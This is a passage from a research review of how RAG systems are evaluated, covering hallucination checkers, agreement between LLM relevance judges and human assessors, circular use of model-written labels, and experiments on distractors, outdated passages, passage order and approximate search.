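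### Checkers against human annotators

Those percentages are balanced accuracies. Ordinary accuracy misleads when most outputs are faithful: if 90 of 100 summaries are faithful, a checker that passes everything is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares,

$$\text{BA}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{hallucinated outputs caught}}{\text{all hallucinated outputs}}+\frac{\text{faithful outputs passed}}{\text{all faithful outputs}}\right),$$

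so a checker that passes everything scores 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Measuring how well automated judges agree with people requires outputs that people have labelled. In RAGTruth, a dataset released in 2024, annotators labelled hallucinations in responses from models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. The responses include summaries, answers to questions, and overviews of structured data. Tamber and colleagues used only the summaries in their main comparison, so its figures don't show how well automated judges handle answers to questions.

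Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, wanted cases that automated checkers find hard. They started from short passages that ten language models had each summarised, ran five popular checkers on the summaries, and looked for disagreement. They kept 115 passages for which the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed passages with garbled text or specialised sports vocabulary, 66 passages and 660 summaries remained in the first version. (Tamber and colleagues count 75 passages and 750 summaries.)

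Eleven annotators, most of them experts on hallucination, marked suspect stretches of text in each summary. An "unwanted" hallucination contradicts the passage or adds something neither supported nor true. A "benign" one adds something the passage lacks but a reader would accept from general knowledge, and a "questionable" one could be judged either way. In the first round, the annotators' agreement on some batches was no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) reached 0.75 for clearly faithful and clearly unwanted cases, and 0.58 with the questionable category included.

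Testing checkers on summaries they disagree about almost guarantees low scores. When five checkers split three to two on a summary, at least two must be wrong, so their average accuracy on such cases can't exceed 60%. Bao and colleagues report that the best checker reached a balanced accuracy of 58%. That result is weak evidence of how checkers perform on ordinary summaries, where many hallucinations are obvious.

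Tamber and colleagues compared checkers on FaithBench, RAGTruth and two other sets of summaries. They left out the benign and questionable cases, which makes their version of FaithBench somewhat easier. These are some of the stronger results:

| Checker | Unit it grades | RAGTruth | FaithBench | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (trained) | Claim | 67.7% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
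| HHEM-2.1-Open (trained) | Summary | 64.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (trained) | Summary | 79.4% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | Summary | 85.1% | 62.5% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini (prompted) | Summary | 79.8% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

No existing method averaged 78% or more, and none exceeded 68.8% on FaithBench. The large prompted models did best overall, though Bespoke-MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, came close. HHEM and GPT-4o were at a disadvantage on FaithBench because both were used to help select the disputed cases.

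The same paper introduces FaithJudge. For each summary it judges, the prompt includes the nine other summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations that people found in them. On FaithBench, with o3-mini as the judge, it flagged 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations (81.3%) and passed 176 of 203 faithful summaries (86.7%), for an average of 84.0%. A majority vote of three other models scored lower, at 80.7%.

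FaithJudge suits a fixed benchmark, where many models summarise the same annotated articles. It can't check live RAG answers in the same way, because nobody has annotated the passages retrieved for a new question.

These error rates determine how much of a real difference between two models a checker will report. If a model truly hallucinates in a share $h$ of its outputs, the checker reports $h$ times its catch rate plus $(1-h)$ times its false-alarm rate. Subtracting the reported rates of two models gives

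$$\text{reported gap}=(2\,\text{BA}-1)\times\text{true gap},$$

provided that the checker makes the same kinds of errors on both. At 84%, a true gap of 10 points shows up as 6.8 points, and at 68.8% it shows up as 3.8. The reported level is off as well. With FaithJudge's false-alarm rate of 13.3%, a model that never hallucinated would appear to do so in about one output in eight. On ordinary summaries the distortion should be smaller.

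The pattern is similar when a model checks citations in RAG answers. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B with NIST's assessors on whether each cited passage supports its sentence. The model gave nearly every system a higher score than the assessors did, but the order of the systems stayed much the same. One system got 0.41 from the assessors and 0.68 from the model, and the best got 0.84 and 0.95. A builder could therefore use such a checker to compare systems, but not to tell users what share of an answer's sentences have support.

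### Agreement on single relevance labels

Two graders can agree often just because one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Suppose a person and a checker each reject two statements out of 100, but not the same two. They agree on 96 statements, and chance alone would give 96.08, so kappa is −0.02. In one of the experiments in *ragR*, the package's checker agreed with human annotators on 98.7% of the labels for context recall, with a kappa of −0.01. Nearly every statement had support, and the checker and the annotators seldom rejected the same ones.

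Correlation can also miss disagreement. A judge that always grades one point higher than people do correlates perfectly with their grades but never matches them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore uses correlation only as a first filter before computing kappa.

Automated judges agree modestly with people on relevance. Upadhyay and colleagues tested UMBRELA on passages that NIST's assessors had graded for TREC between 2019 and 2023. Kappa was between 0.31 and 0.37 on the four grades, and between 0.42 and 0.50 when they merged the grades into relevant and not relevant. GPT-4o matched about 75% of the assessors' zeros but only about 30% of their twos. *TRUE* (2025), which tests another labelling method, reports kappas from roughly 0.20 to 0.45, also with better agreement on merged grades.

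The TREC 2025 track set a harder task. Its questions were several sentences long, and the grade, from 0 to 4, depended on how many parts of the question a passage covered. The best automated judge, GPT-OSS 120B, matched the assessors on 34% of labels, with a kappa of 0.21. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each matched 29%, with kappas of 0.10 and 0.15 respectively. These are 2025 models, and today's may do better, but GPT-OSS 120B is less capable than GPT-5, so greater capability alone may not bring a judge closer to the assessors.

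Part of the disagreement comes from the assessors. For the question "what is the daily life of thai people", one assessor gave the highest grade to a passage describing the Thai flag. GPT-4o gave it a 0, which seems right. Other disagreements depend on interpretation, such as whether a passage about recycling batteries and light bulbs answers a question about disposing of electronic devices. The TREC studies can't show how much of the gap is human disagreement unless two people grade the same passages. People can agree well when they judge answers for accuracy. *Judge's Verdict* reports a kappa of 0.80 between human graders.

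Automated judges can be more lenient or stricter than people. In TREC 2024, assessors graded an average of 172 passages per question as irrelevant, while UMBRELA gave that grade to only 108 of the same passages. The Bing method that UMBRELA copies was stricter than people in an earlier test. In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), the model labeled 44% of documents irrelevant, while assessors labeled 33% irrelevant. Assessors agreed with 94% of the model's "relevant" labels but only 68% of its "not relevant" labels. Changing the judge or the prompt may therefore change retrieval scores even when the retriever stays the same.

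### Agreement on the ranking of systems

A judge that often mislabels single passages can still rank systems well, because random errors cancel in an average. If the score on one question has reliability $\rho$, the average over $n$ questions has reliability

$$\rho_n=\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

A reliability of just 0.2 on one question becomes 0.87 over 27 questions. Leniency doesn't matter either if it raises every system's score equally.

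Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested this on 77 submissions from 19 teams to the TREC 2024 RAG track. NIST's assessors graded passages for 27 questions, and UMBRELA graded the same passages. The table shows Kendall's correlation between the resulting rankings of the submissions:

| Retrieval score | Average of 27 questions | Average of 9 questions | Single question |
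|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Recall@100 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.89 means that people and the judge order about 5% of pairs of retrievers differently. On a single question, they order about 22% of pairs differently by nDCG@20. UMBRELA's labels could help a builder choose between retrievers, but they are much weaker evidence about which retriever worked better for a particular user.

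The good results also depend on scores that cover many results in the ranked list, whereas a RAG generator usually reads only the first few passages. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that model-written labels for Brazilian Portuguese test collections reproduced the ranking of systems on nDCG@10 but not on precision@10 or recall@10.

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's judgments can replace manual ones for ranking submissions in evaluations like TREC. They also tested two ways of combining people and models. In one, the model removed passages it labeled irrelevant before people graded the rest. In the other, people corrected the model's grades. Neither obviously improved the match with fully manual rankings, but each method was used on different questions, so the comparison is rough.

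### The case against automated answer keys

Soboroff, who works at NIST and also co-wrote the TREC 2024 study, argues that a model should not write the labels at all. Deciding whether a passage is relevant is what a retriever does, so an evaluation with model-written labels compares one retrieval system with another. It therefore can't measure performance beyond the judge's own. If GPT-4o writes the answer key, a retriever that ranks passages exactly as GPT-4o does gets a perfect score. A better retriever loses points when it promotes a good passage that GPT-4o wrongly graded 0, so newer and better models would tend to look worse.

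Human labels also limit the performance that an evaluation can measure. Soboroff accepts this limit because search systems are meant to serve people. He also accepts some uses of models, such as looking for assessors' mistakes or judging with information that the systems under test lack. FaithJudge has such information because it works from human annotations of the same article.

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) re-examined the TREC 2024 results. The correlation of 0.89 covers every submission, including some very weak ones that any judge could place at the bottom. Among the best 20 systems by human labels, it falls to 0.51, so people and UMBRELA order about a quarter of the pairs differently. Some of the drop comes from the narrower range and from noise in the human ranking, which rests on 27 questions. Clarke and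 Dietz acknowledge that chance could explain some of the differences. Even so, someone comparing a few strong retrievers can't rely on the 0.89.

Clarke's group at Waterloo designed a submission to exploit UMBRELA, the automated judge. The team pooled the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and ranked them mainly by GPT-4o's preferences. The submission ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the human assessors'.

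Finally, they simulated every team doing something similar by re-ranking every submission with UMBRELA's labels and then scoring the results with those same labels. Among the top 60 systems, the correlation with the human ranking fell to 0.63. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on nDCG with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. Among the top five, the correlation was −0.40, but this is based on only ten pairs, seven of them in the wrong order.

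In the simulation, re-ranking with UMBRELA's labels improved the submissions according to the human assessors, so the labels do contain information about relevance. The problem comes from using the same labels both to re-rank submissions and to score them.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) gives an early reply to the worry about circular evaluation, suggesting that a judge might be too expensive to use as a retriever or might know more than the retriever does. Cost is a weak defence, as the paper recognises, because a system can run an expensive model on only the few passages at the top of its list. RAG systems already do this when they re-rank. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tests the reverse, using re-ranking models to produce relevance labels.

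The TREC organisers present the correlations in their 2024 study partly as a response to Soboroff. In their overview of the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues again describe automated labels as reliable for ranking whole submissions and less reliable for single questions. In that track, automated and human labels put the same two retrieval systems in first and second place on nDCG@30. This supports using automated labels when the systems differ widely, but it doesn't address the objection about systems that contain the judge.

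### One model family in every role

In many RAG systems, one company's models re-rank the passages, write the answer and grade it. Suppose a model treats the £204 limit as applying to earnings before tax. As the re-ranker, it may lower the rank of the passage that explains which deductions count. As the generator, it wrongly answers that a carer who earns £215 before tax and £200 after can't claim. As the judge, it makes the same mistake and approves the answer. All the scores look fine because the stages share the error, so no disagreement between them exposes it.

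Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested this for ranking and judging. They used Gemini models to judge rankings of TREC passages from 2019 and 2020. Some rankings came from language models. Others came directly from the human labels, including a "perfect" version and several with deliberate errors. For 2019, the nDCG@10 scores of two of them were:

| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
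|---|---|---|
| Perfect order by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Order chosen by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's ordering of all 14 rankings in the study had a Kendall correlation of only 0.08 with the human ordering for 2019, while UMBRELA had reached 0.89 on the systems submitted to TREC that year. The two judges agreed with people about equally well on single passages, with kappas of 0.46 and 0.50 on merged grades, but they were ordering different sets of systems. Averaging over more questions won't remove a judge's errors when those errors correlate with the way some systems rank passages.

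Balog and colleagues call this a bias towards rankers based on language models, but the result may not reflect favouritism. An order built from human labels can't be beaten when those labels are used for scoring, so it must lose some of that advantage under any judge that disagrees with them. The result shows that the rankers and the judge rate relevance similarly to each other and differently from the human assessors. It doesn't show whether a common model family is the cause, because the rankers in the test also used Google's models.

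Mixing model families may not remove the circularity. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Fröbe and colleagues in which, according to its title, language models agree with one another on relevance more than they agree with people.

There is weaker evidence that judges prefer text written by models. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite about 4,000 passages and Gemini 1.5 Pro grade both versions. If anything, the rewritten passages got slightly lower grades. An older test of chat answers, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), found that some judges favoured certain models more than human raters did, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Style may matter more than authorship. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) cites studies in which judges rewarded fluency and an authoritative tone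 regardless of correctness, which would help a confident answer such as "No, the limit is £151".

### Metric libraries on one company's documents

Developers of RAG systems often score them using a software library, with a judge model and prompts already chosen. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, tested four such libraries (Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik) on a French-language system at the telecoms company Orange. Employees wrote 96 questions about internal documents, along with reference answers, and marked the text that supported each answer. The system retrieved five passages per question and passed them to GPT-3.5. Two evaluators graded GPT-3.5's answers from 1 (off topic) to 5 (factual, relevant and suitably detailed). Their grades correlated at 0.85, so they were a fairly reliable benchmark for the libraries' scores.

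The libraries' faithfulness and hallucination scores correlated only weakly with these grades. Brabant expected this, because the scores don't use the reference answer. RAGChecker's scores, which do use it, had the strongest correlations. METEOR, a much older measure based on matching words, also correlated surprisingly well.

As a benchmark for retrieval, Brabant computed recall as the share of words in the marked text that appeared in the retrieved passages. This recall correlated with the answer grades at 0.35, and a cruder version, which gave credit for any passage from the right document, correlated at 0.05. Several of the libraries' retrieval scores correlated more strongly with the answer grades than with recall. One of them, RAGChecker's claim recall, correlated with the grades at close to 0.7. The difference between claim recall and ordinary recall is unlikely to be due to chance,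 since with 96 questions the 95% intervals are roughly 0.58 to 0.79 for claim recall and 0.16 to 0.52 for ordinary recall.

Brabant doubts that retrieval quality alone could produce such a high correlation. The score may partly reflect how easy it is to extract the answer from the passages, or how easy the question is. A score that measured only question difficulty would still correlate with the grades, since easy questions get better answers. But it would be useless for comparing systems, because every system would get the same score.

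Another, more favourable explanation is that claim recall is closer to measuring sufficiency than word-level recall is, so it should predict the grades better. Word-level recall gives credit only for the exact text that an employee marked, so a retriever that finds the same fact in another document gets no credit. Claim recall checks whether the passages support the claims in the reference answer, whichever documents they come from.

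Brabant recommends testing at least two systems and computing correlations across systems within each question, which removes the effect of question difficulty. The Orange data don't allow this analysis because each question had only one set of passages and one answer.

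## Experiments that change the retrieved passages

An experiment can separate the effect of good retrieval from that of easy questions by giving the same model the same question with different passages. Any difference in the answers then comes from the passages or from randomness in the model's output. Most of the studies below remove that randomness by having the model always pick its most probable next word.

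### Wrong passages beside the right one

Amiraz and colleagues tested whether a passage's distracting effect predicts harm when the prompt also contains the right passage. They defined this effect as the chance that a model given only that passage answers the question instead of declining. Seven open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered Wikipedia questions from Natural Questions. Each model received the right passage alone, then with a weak distractor (an effect below 0.2), then with a strong one (above 0.8). The distractors came from retrievers or were written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the written passages, for example, hedged a wrong answer with "may" or called it a common misconception.

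A strong distractor lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points, and a weak one by 0.5 to 5.4. Trappolini and colleagues surrounded one relevant passage with four distractors, all weak or all strong. Four models appear in both studies:

| Model | Right passage alone | With 1 weak | With 1 strong | With 4 weak | With 4 strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 75.6% |
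| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% | 89.4% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 87.8% | 78.7% |

The levels in the last two columns aren't comparable with the others, because Amiraz and colleagues looked for the reference answer's exact words and Trappolini and colleagues used an LLM judge.

Standard ranking scores are the same for the last two columns. For the four models in the table, replacing one weak distractor with a strong one lowered performance by 6.4 points on average, and replacing all four distractors lowered it by 7.2. The first convincing wrong passage may therefore cause most of the drop, though the two studies used different samples of questions and different graders.

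Amiraz and colleagues chose strong distractors by how each model had reacted to them, so an average wrong passage should do less harm. Their measure is also flawed because it counts a model as distracted when the model ignores the instruction to decline and gives the right answer from memory. They reply that this affects all passages for a question alike. That is a fair defence when the measure is only used to rank passages for one question, but not when it is compared with fixed cut-offs such as 0.2 and 0.8.

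Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found at least one strong distractor in the top ten results for over 60% of questions when they used retrievers based on embeddings. This count covers passages that would mislead the model if it saw them alone. The table shows that even a strong distractor usually leaves the answer unchanged when the right passage is also present. Their conclusion that retrievers return passages that degrade accuracy for more than 60% of questions is therefore too strong.

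Another test by Trappolini and colleagues shows that a relevance score can fail to reflect how often a model answers wrongly. They chose five of the 25 passages retrieved for each question in two ways, both of which put every relevant passage ahead of every irrelevant one. The first method filled any remaining places in the retriever's order. The second filled them with the least distracting passages, and also favoured relevant passages that the model was likely to answer from. The second method raised the share of correct answers by only 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, but it cut wrong answers by 40% to 68%, depending on the model. Llama 3.3 70B gave wrong answers to 9.5% of questions with the first method and 3.0% with the second, mostly because it declined to answer more often.

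The harm also depends on the generator's training. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on prompts full of strong distractors. Its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 12.8% to 32.0% without a relevant passage and from 56.7% to 59.8% with one. The test passages did not change, so any retrieval score would have stayed the same.

### True passages about the wrong year

The old benefit guide with the £151 limit was accurate when it was published. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares such out-of-scope passages with plainly false ones. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. An out-of-scope passage gives the 2016 figure with the correct date, while a false passage gives the same figure as if it applied in 2015. Both point to the same wrong option in a multiple-choice list, which also includes "Insufficient information".

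Six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered 959 such questions. The figures cover only questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage, so a switch to the wrong option shows the passage's influence. (The rows with the correct passage leave out the few questions that a model then got wrong with the correct passage alone.)

| What the model read | Switched after an out-of-scope passage | Switched after a false passage |
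|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage only | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Misleading and correct passages, average of both orders | 0.9% | 21.0% |

Including the correct passage almost eliminates the effect of the out-of-scope one, because the two don't contradict each other. If the old guide says its limit applies to 2024–25, and the retriever also finds the current page, models like these should seldom be misled. But an undated copy that gives the limit as £151 works like a false passage.

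The models' failure to notice the wrong year explains only part of the problem. On a subset of 200 questions, they recognised 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages as not applying to the question. When a passage they had recognised was the only one given, they still chose its answer 20.3% of the time. Telling the models to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to decline, roughly halved the errors from out-of-scope passages, mainly because the models declined more often. It also lowered accuracy, even when the correct passage was present.

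The models had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first, which probably made them easier to mislead. The passages were also cleaner than most search results, each with one claim and an explicit date, place or name.

### Where the right passage stands

An nDCG score falls as the relevant passage moves down the list, on the assumption that readers lose patience. A language model receives the whole list at once. Cuconasu and colleagues moved one relevant passage through a prompt with four weak distractors and had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from three datasets. With a single relevant passage, nDCG is simply $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, which gives the last row:

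| Position of the relevant passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| nDCG@5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Accuracy follows a shallow U as the relevant passage moves down the list. It is highest when the passage comes last, next to the question, where nDCG is lowest. Trappolini and colleagues draw the same contrast for two other ranking scores that reward early positions. The effect of a strong distractor also follows a U. When Cuconasu and colleagues moved a strong distractor through the list, the chance that the model answered instead of declining was 36% to 44% at the ends and 28% to 34% in the middle.

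They then gave four models the top five passages from real searches, in five orders. These were the retriever's order, its reverse, a random shuffle and two orders designed to exploit the U-shaped effect of position. On 1,500 questions, no order gave significantly different results from the shuffle. They argue that relevant passages and strong distractors both tend to rank near the top, so an order that puts one in a favourable position does the same for the other.

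The paper calls the effect of passage order in realistic retrieval "marginal", which describes three of the four models better than it describes Qwen 2.5 7B. With the best retriever, Qwen scored 68.5% with the passages in the retriever's order and 71.7% in the best order, a gap of 3.2 points. In the controlled test, the gap between its best and worst positions was 3.7 points. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy differed by only 1.1 points between orders. The choice of retriever had a much larger effect than passage order. Qwen's accuracy was 51.2% with keyword search and 68.5% with embeddings and a re-ranker. For short lists like these, the presence of the evidence should therefore predict accuracy better than its exact rank.

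The order of passages can still matter a lot when they contradict each other. In the *MisleadQA* experiment, the models switched to the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first and 3.9% of the time when the correct passage came first. A re-ranker that puts the current page above an undated old copy may therefore prevent errors, though the experiment used only two short passages per prompt.

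### Passages with and without enough information

Joren and colleagues had people label the passages for their 115 difficult questions as sufficient or not. The annotators saw the question and the passages, but not the reference answer or any model's response. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels. A simpler method, which checked whether the reference answer appeared in the passages, matched 81%.

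The full results add refusals and wrong answers to the shares of correct answers:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
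| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious model when it had the evidence, answering wrongly 3.2% of the time, but it answered wrongly more than a third of the time when it didn't have the evidence.

Joren and colleagues only sorted the passages, whereas the other experiments altered them. Questions with insufficient passages may also be harder, for example because they are about obscure people. Supplying the missing facts would therefore probably raise accuracy by less than the gap between the two halves of the table, which is 59 points for GPT-4o and 76 for Claude.

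Joren and colleagues varied whether models received any passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 18.6%, but GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Models should decline less when they have evidence, but Claude and Gemini also started answering from passages that didn't contain enough information.

A sufficiency label can still help flag doubtful answers. Joren and colleagues combined it with the model's own estimate of its confidence and had the system decline the riskiest questions. Among the questions the system did answer, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. It added nothing for Gemma on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, where the model was seldom right anyway.

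### Removing the answer from a passage

To test insufficiency by experiment, one can delete the answer and leave the rest of the passage alone. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *RARE*, a robustness benchmark that shares its name with Cho and Lee's but is a separate project. They wrote questions automatically from company filings, OECD economic surveys and reports on US housing grants, and tested nine models on 6,000 of them. They changed the documents in three ways:

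- deleting the words or sentence that held the answer
- translating the passage into another language and back, which changes the wording and keeps the answer
- substituting the top three passages from each of three real retrievers

They also altered the questions, by adding typing errors, synonyms, different grammar or irrelevant information.

The benchmark's robustness score is the share of responses that are acceptable under a fixed rule. A model that can answer a question without any documents must answer correctly whichever documents it is given. Otherwise, it must answer correctly when the documents contain the evidence and report that the information is missing when they don't.

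| Model | Altered questions | Altered documents | Real retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.631 | 0.469 | 0.592 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.612 | 0.395 | 0.351 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 |

All nine models scored lower with altered documents than with altered questions. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini scored even lower with real retrieval, although Zeng and colleagues call documents the weakest point regardless of the model.

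The scoring rule makes the document scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model can recall that the carer's limit is £204, but is given a page from which the researchers have cut that figure. The prompt in the paper's appendix tells the model to answer strictly from the text, and to reply "no such info" if the text isn't related to the question. A model that follows the prompt and declines gets no credit, because it could have answered from memory. The low scores may therefore partly reflect models following the prompt, which makes them weak evidence that changed documents confuse models. They do show how much a robustness score depends on which behaviour the scoring rule rewards when a model's memory and its documents differ.

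### When search misses the nearest passages

Comparing a question with every vector in a large collection is slow, so many systems use approximate search, which checks only some of them. Engineers measure its quality by a different kind of recall, the share of the exact nearest neighbours (the passages with the most similar vectors) that it returns. These passages are not necessarily relevant to the question.

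Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, lowered this recall on purpose, from 1.0 to 0.4. The prompt always held ten passages. At 0.4, four of the exact top ten remained, and the six next-nearest passages replaced the others. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote the answers. Over the whole range of recall, their quality scores varied very little:

| Dataset | Questions | Semantic similarity | BERTScore | Grade out of 10 |
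|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 200 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.75–0.76 | 9.13–9.19 |
| MS MARCO | 200 | 0.51–0.53 | 0.76 | 8.95–9.01 |
| PubMedQA | 200 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.80 | 8.66–8.73 |
| SciFact | 292 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.86–0.87 | 8.80–8.92 |
| NFCorpus | 117 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.81–0.84 | 8.71–8.83 |

Semantic similarity compares a single vector for the whole answer with one for a reference answer, while BERTScore compares the vectors of individual words. A language model gives the grade. People wrote the reference answers for the first three datasets. For the other two, the reference was the same model's own answer at full recall, so the scores for those two measure consistency rather than correctness.

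The answers may really have been robust, because the replacement passages were almost as close to the question as the ones they displaced. They never fell below 0.93 on a scale where 1 means equally close. If the swap left the first four results in place, the best passage also usually stayed in the prompt.

But the quality scores also look insensitive. An average grade above 9 on HotpotQA is hard to believe for a model with 8 billion parameters, because the much stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 67.5% of the HotpotQA questions correctly in Joren and colleagues' study, even with sufficient passages. Similarity scores can also miss factual errors. "The limit is £151 a week" and "The limit is £204 a week" differ in one figure, so they would probably score as close matches. The sweep stopped at 0.4. A run with useless passages, or none, would have shown how far the scores fall when retrieval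 fails completely. Without that run, a flat line could mean either that the answers stayed good or that the scores missed a decline.

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis recommend replacing recall with the closeness measure, 1/Ratio, because it tracked answer quality with an error under 3%, compared with about 30% for recall. This is a weak test because answer quality hardly changed, so any score that also hardly changed would have tracked it. A score fixed at 1 would have done about as well.

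The experiment does support the narrower point that a RAG system doesn't need retrieval that matches exact search almost perfectly. In the paper's speed tests, search that reached 0.95 recall handled about a third as many queries per second as search that reached 0.95 on 1/Ratio. This doesn't mean that answers stay as good when search misses the relevant passage. The paper cites a RAG case study in which systems with similar average recall gave noticeably different answers, since an average can hide a few questions on which search fails badly.

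### Stronger models

Most of these experiments used small or older models, and stronger ones may be harder to distract. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) adds distractors to 11 existing tests. With two kinds of distractor, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.5 to 3.0 points on the three RAG datasets, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.0 to 12.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over all 11 tests fell much further, from 77.8 to 62.5 with the more harmful kind, but most of that drop came from tasks other than RAG, such as one test of tool use where its score fell from 74.8 to 40.0.

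*When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), a study of questions about public companies, is less reassuring. It measured how often answers that were correct without any context became incorrect when irrelevant text was added to the prompt. GPT-5 lost half of its correct answers (plus or minus 17 percentage points) on a group of questions it had answered correctly about 58% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 66%, 15% and 59% of its correct answers in three groups of questions. In the first of these, it had been right about a quarter of the time.

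Such erratic figures suggest a lot of noise. Models' answers tend to vary on questions they often get wrong, so some of the answers might have changed even without the added text. The measure also doesn't distinguish a false answer from a refusal, and refusing is reasonable if a model takes irrelevant text as a sign that it lacks the evidence.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all date from 2025. *MisleadQA* used two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to check its questions, and also used GPT-6 Astra to help word its passages, but it tested neither model. Its 21% error rate with the correct passage present comes from much smaller models and may overestimate the error rate of a system built on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

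## Correlation studies on short-answer questions

In controlled experiments, researchers pick the passages themselves. Someone building a retrieval-augmented system has to use what the retriever returns, and wants to know whether a good retrieval score on a question usually means a good answer.

### Small correlations, better averages

Tian and colleagues looked for this link on 97 questions from TREC 2019 and 2020, for which NIST's assessors had graded many passages. They added 6,980 questions from MS MARCO, Microsoft's collection of search queries and web passages. These have only about one known relevant passage each. Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered the questions with and without passages. The passages came from BM25 or from MonoT5, a neural model that re-ranks BM25's top 100. For the TREC questions, they also tested one prompt with only passages the assessors had judged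 relevant and another with only passages judged non-relevant.

The table shows average utility, the relative gain over answering without passages:

| Questions | Source of passages | 2 passages | 5 passages | 10 passages | 15 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 (43) | BM25 | 5.8% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| | MonoT5 | 11.6% | 9.9% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| | Relevant only | 10.3% | 12.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% |
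| | Non-relevant only | −3.6% | −0.6% | −0.3% | 0.1% |
| TREC 2020 (54) | BM25 | 9.6% | 12.0% | 12.4% | 13.3% |
| | MonoT5 | 13.7% | 15.5% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| | Relevant only | 14.0% | 15.0% | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| | Non-relevant only | −2.2% | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.3% |
| MS MARCO (6,980) | BM25 | 4.1% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | MonoT5 | 9.2% | 9.4% | 9.7% | 9.2% |

Across the TREC questions, nDCG and utility had a small positive correlation. With five passages, some questions gained little even from highly relevant passages, but none gained a lot from passages of low relevance. High relevance therefore seems necessary for a large gain, but not sufficient.

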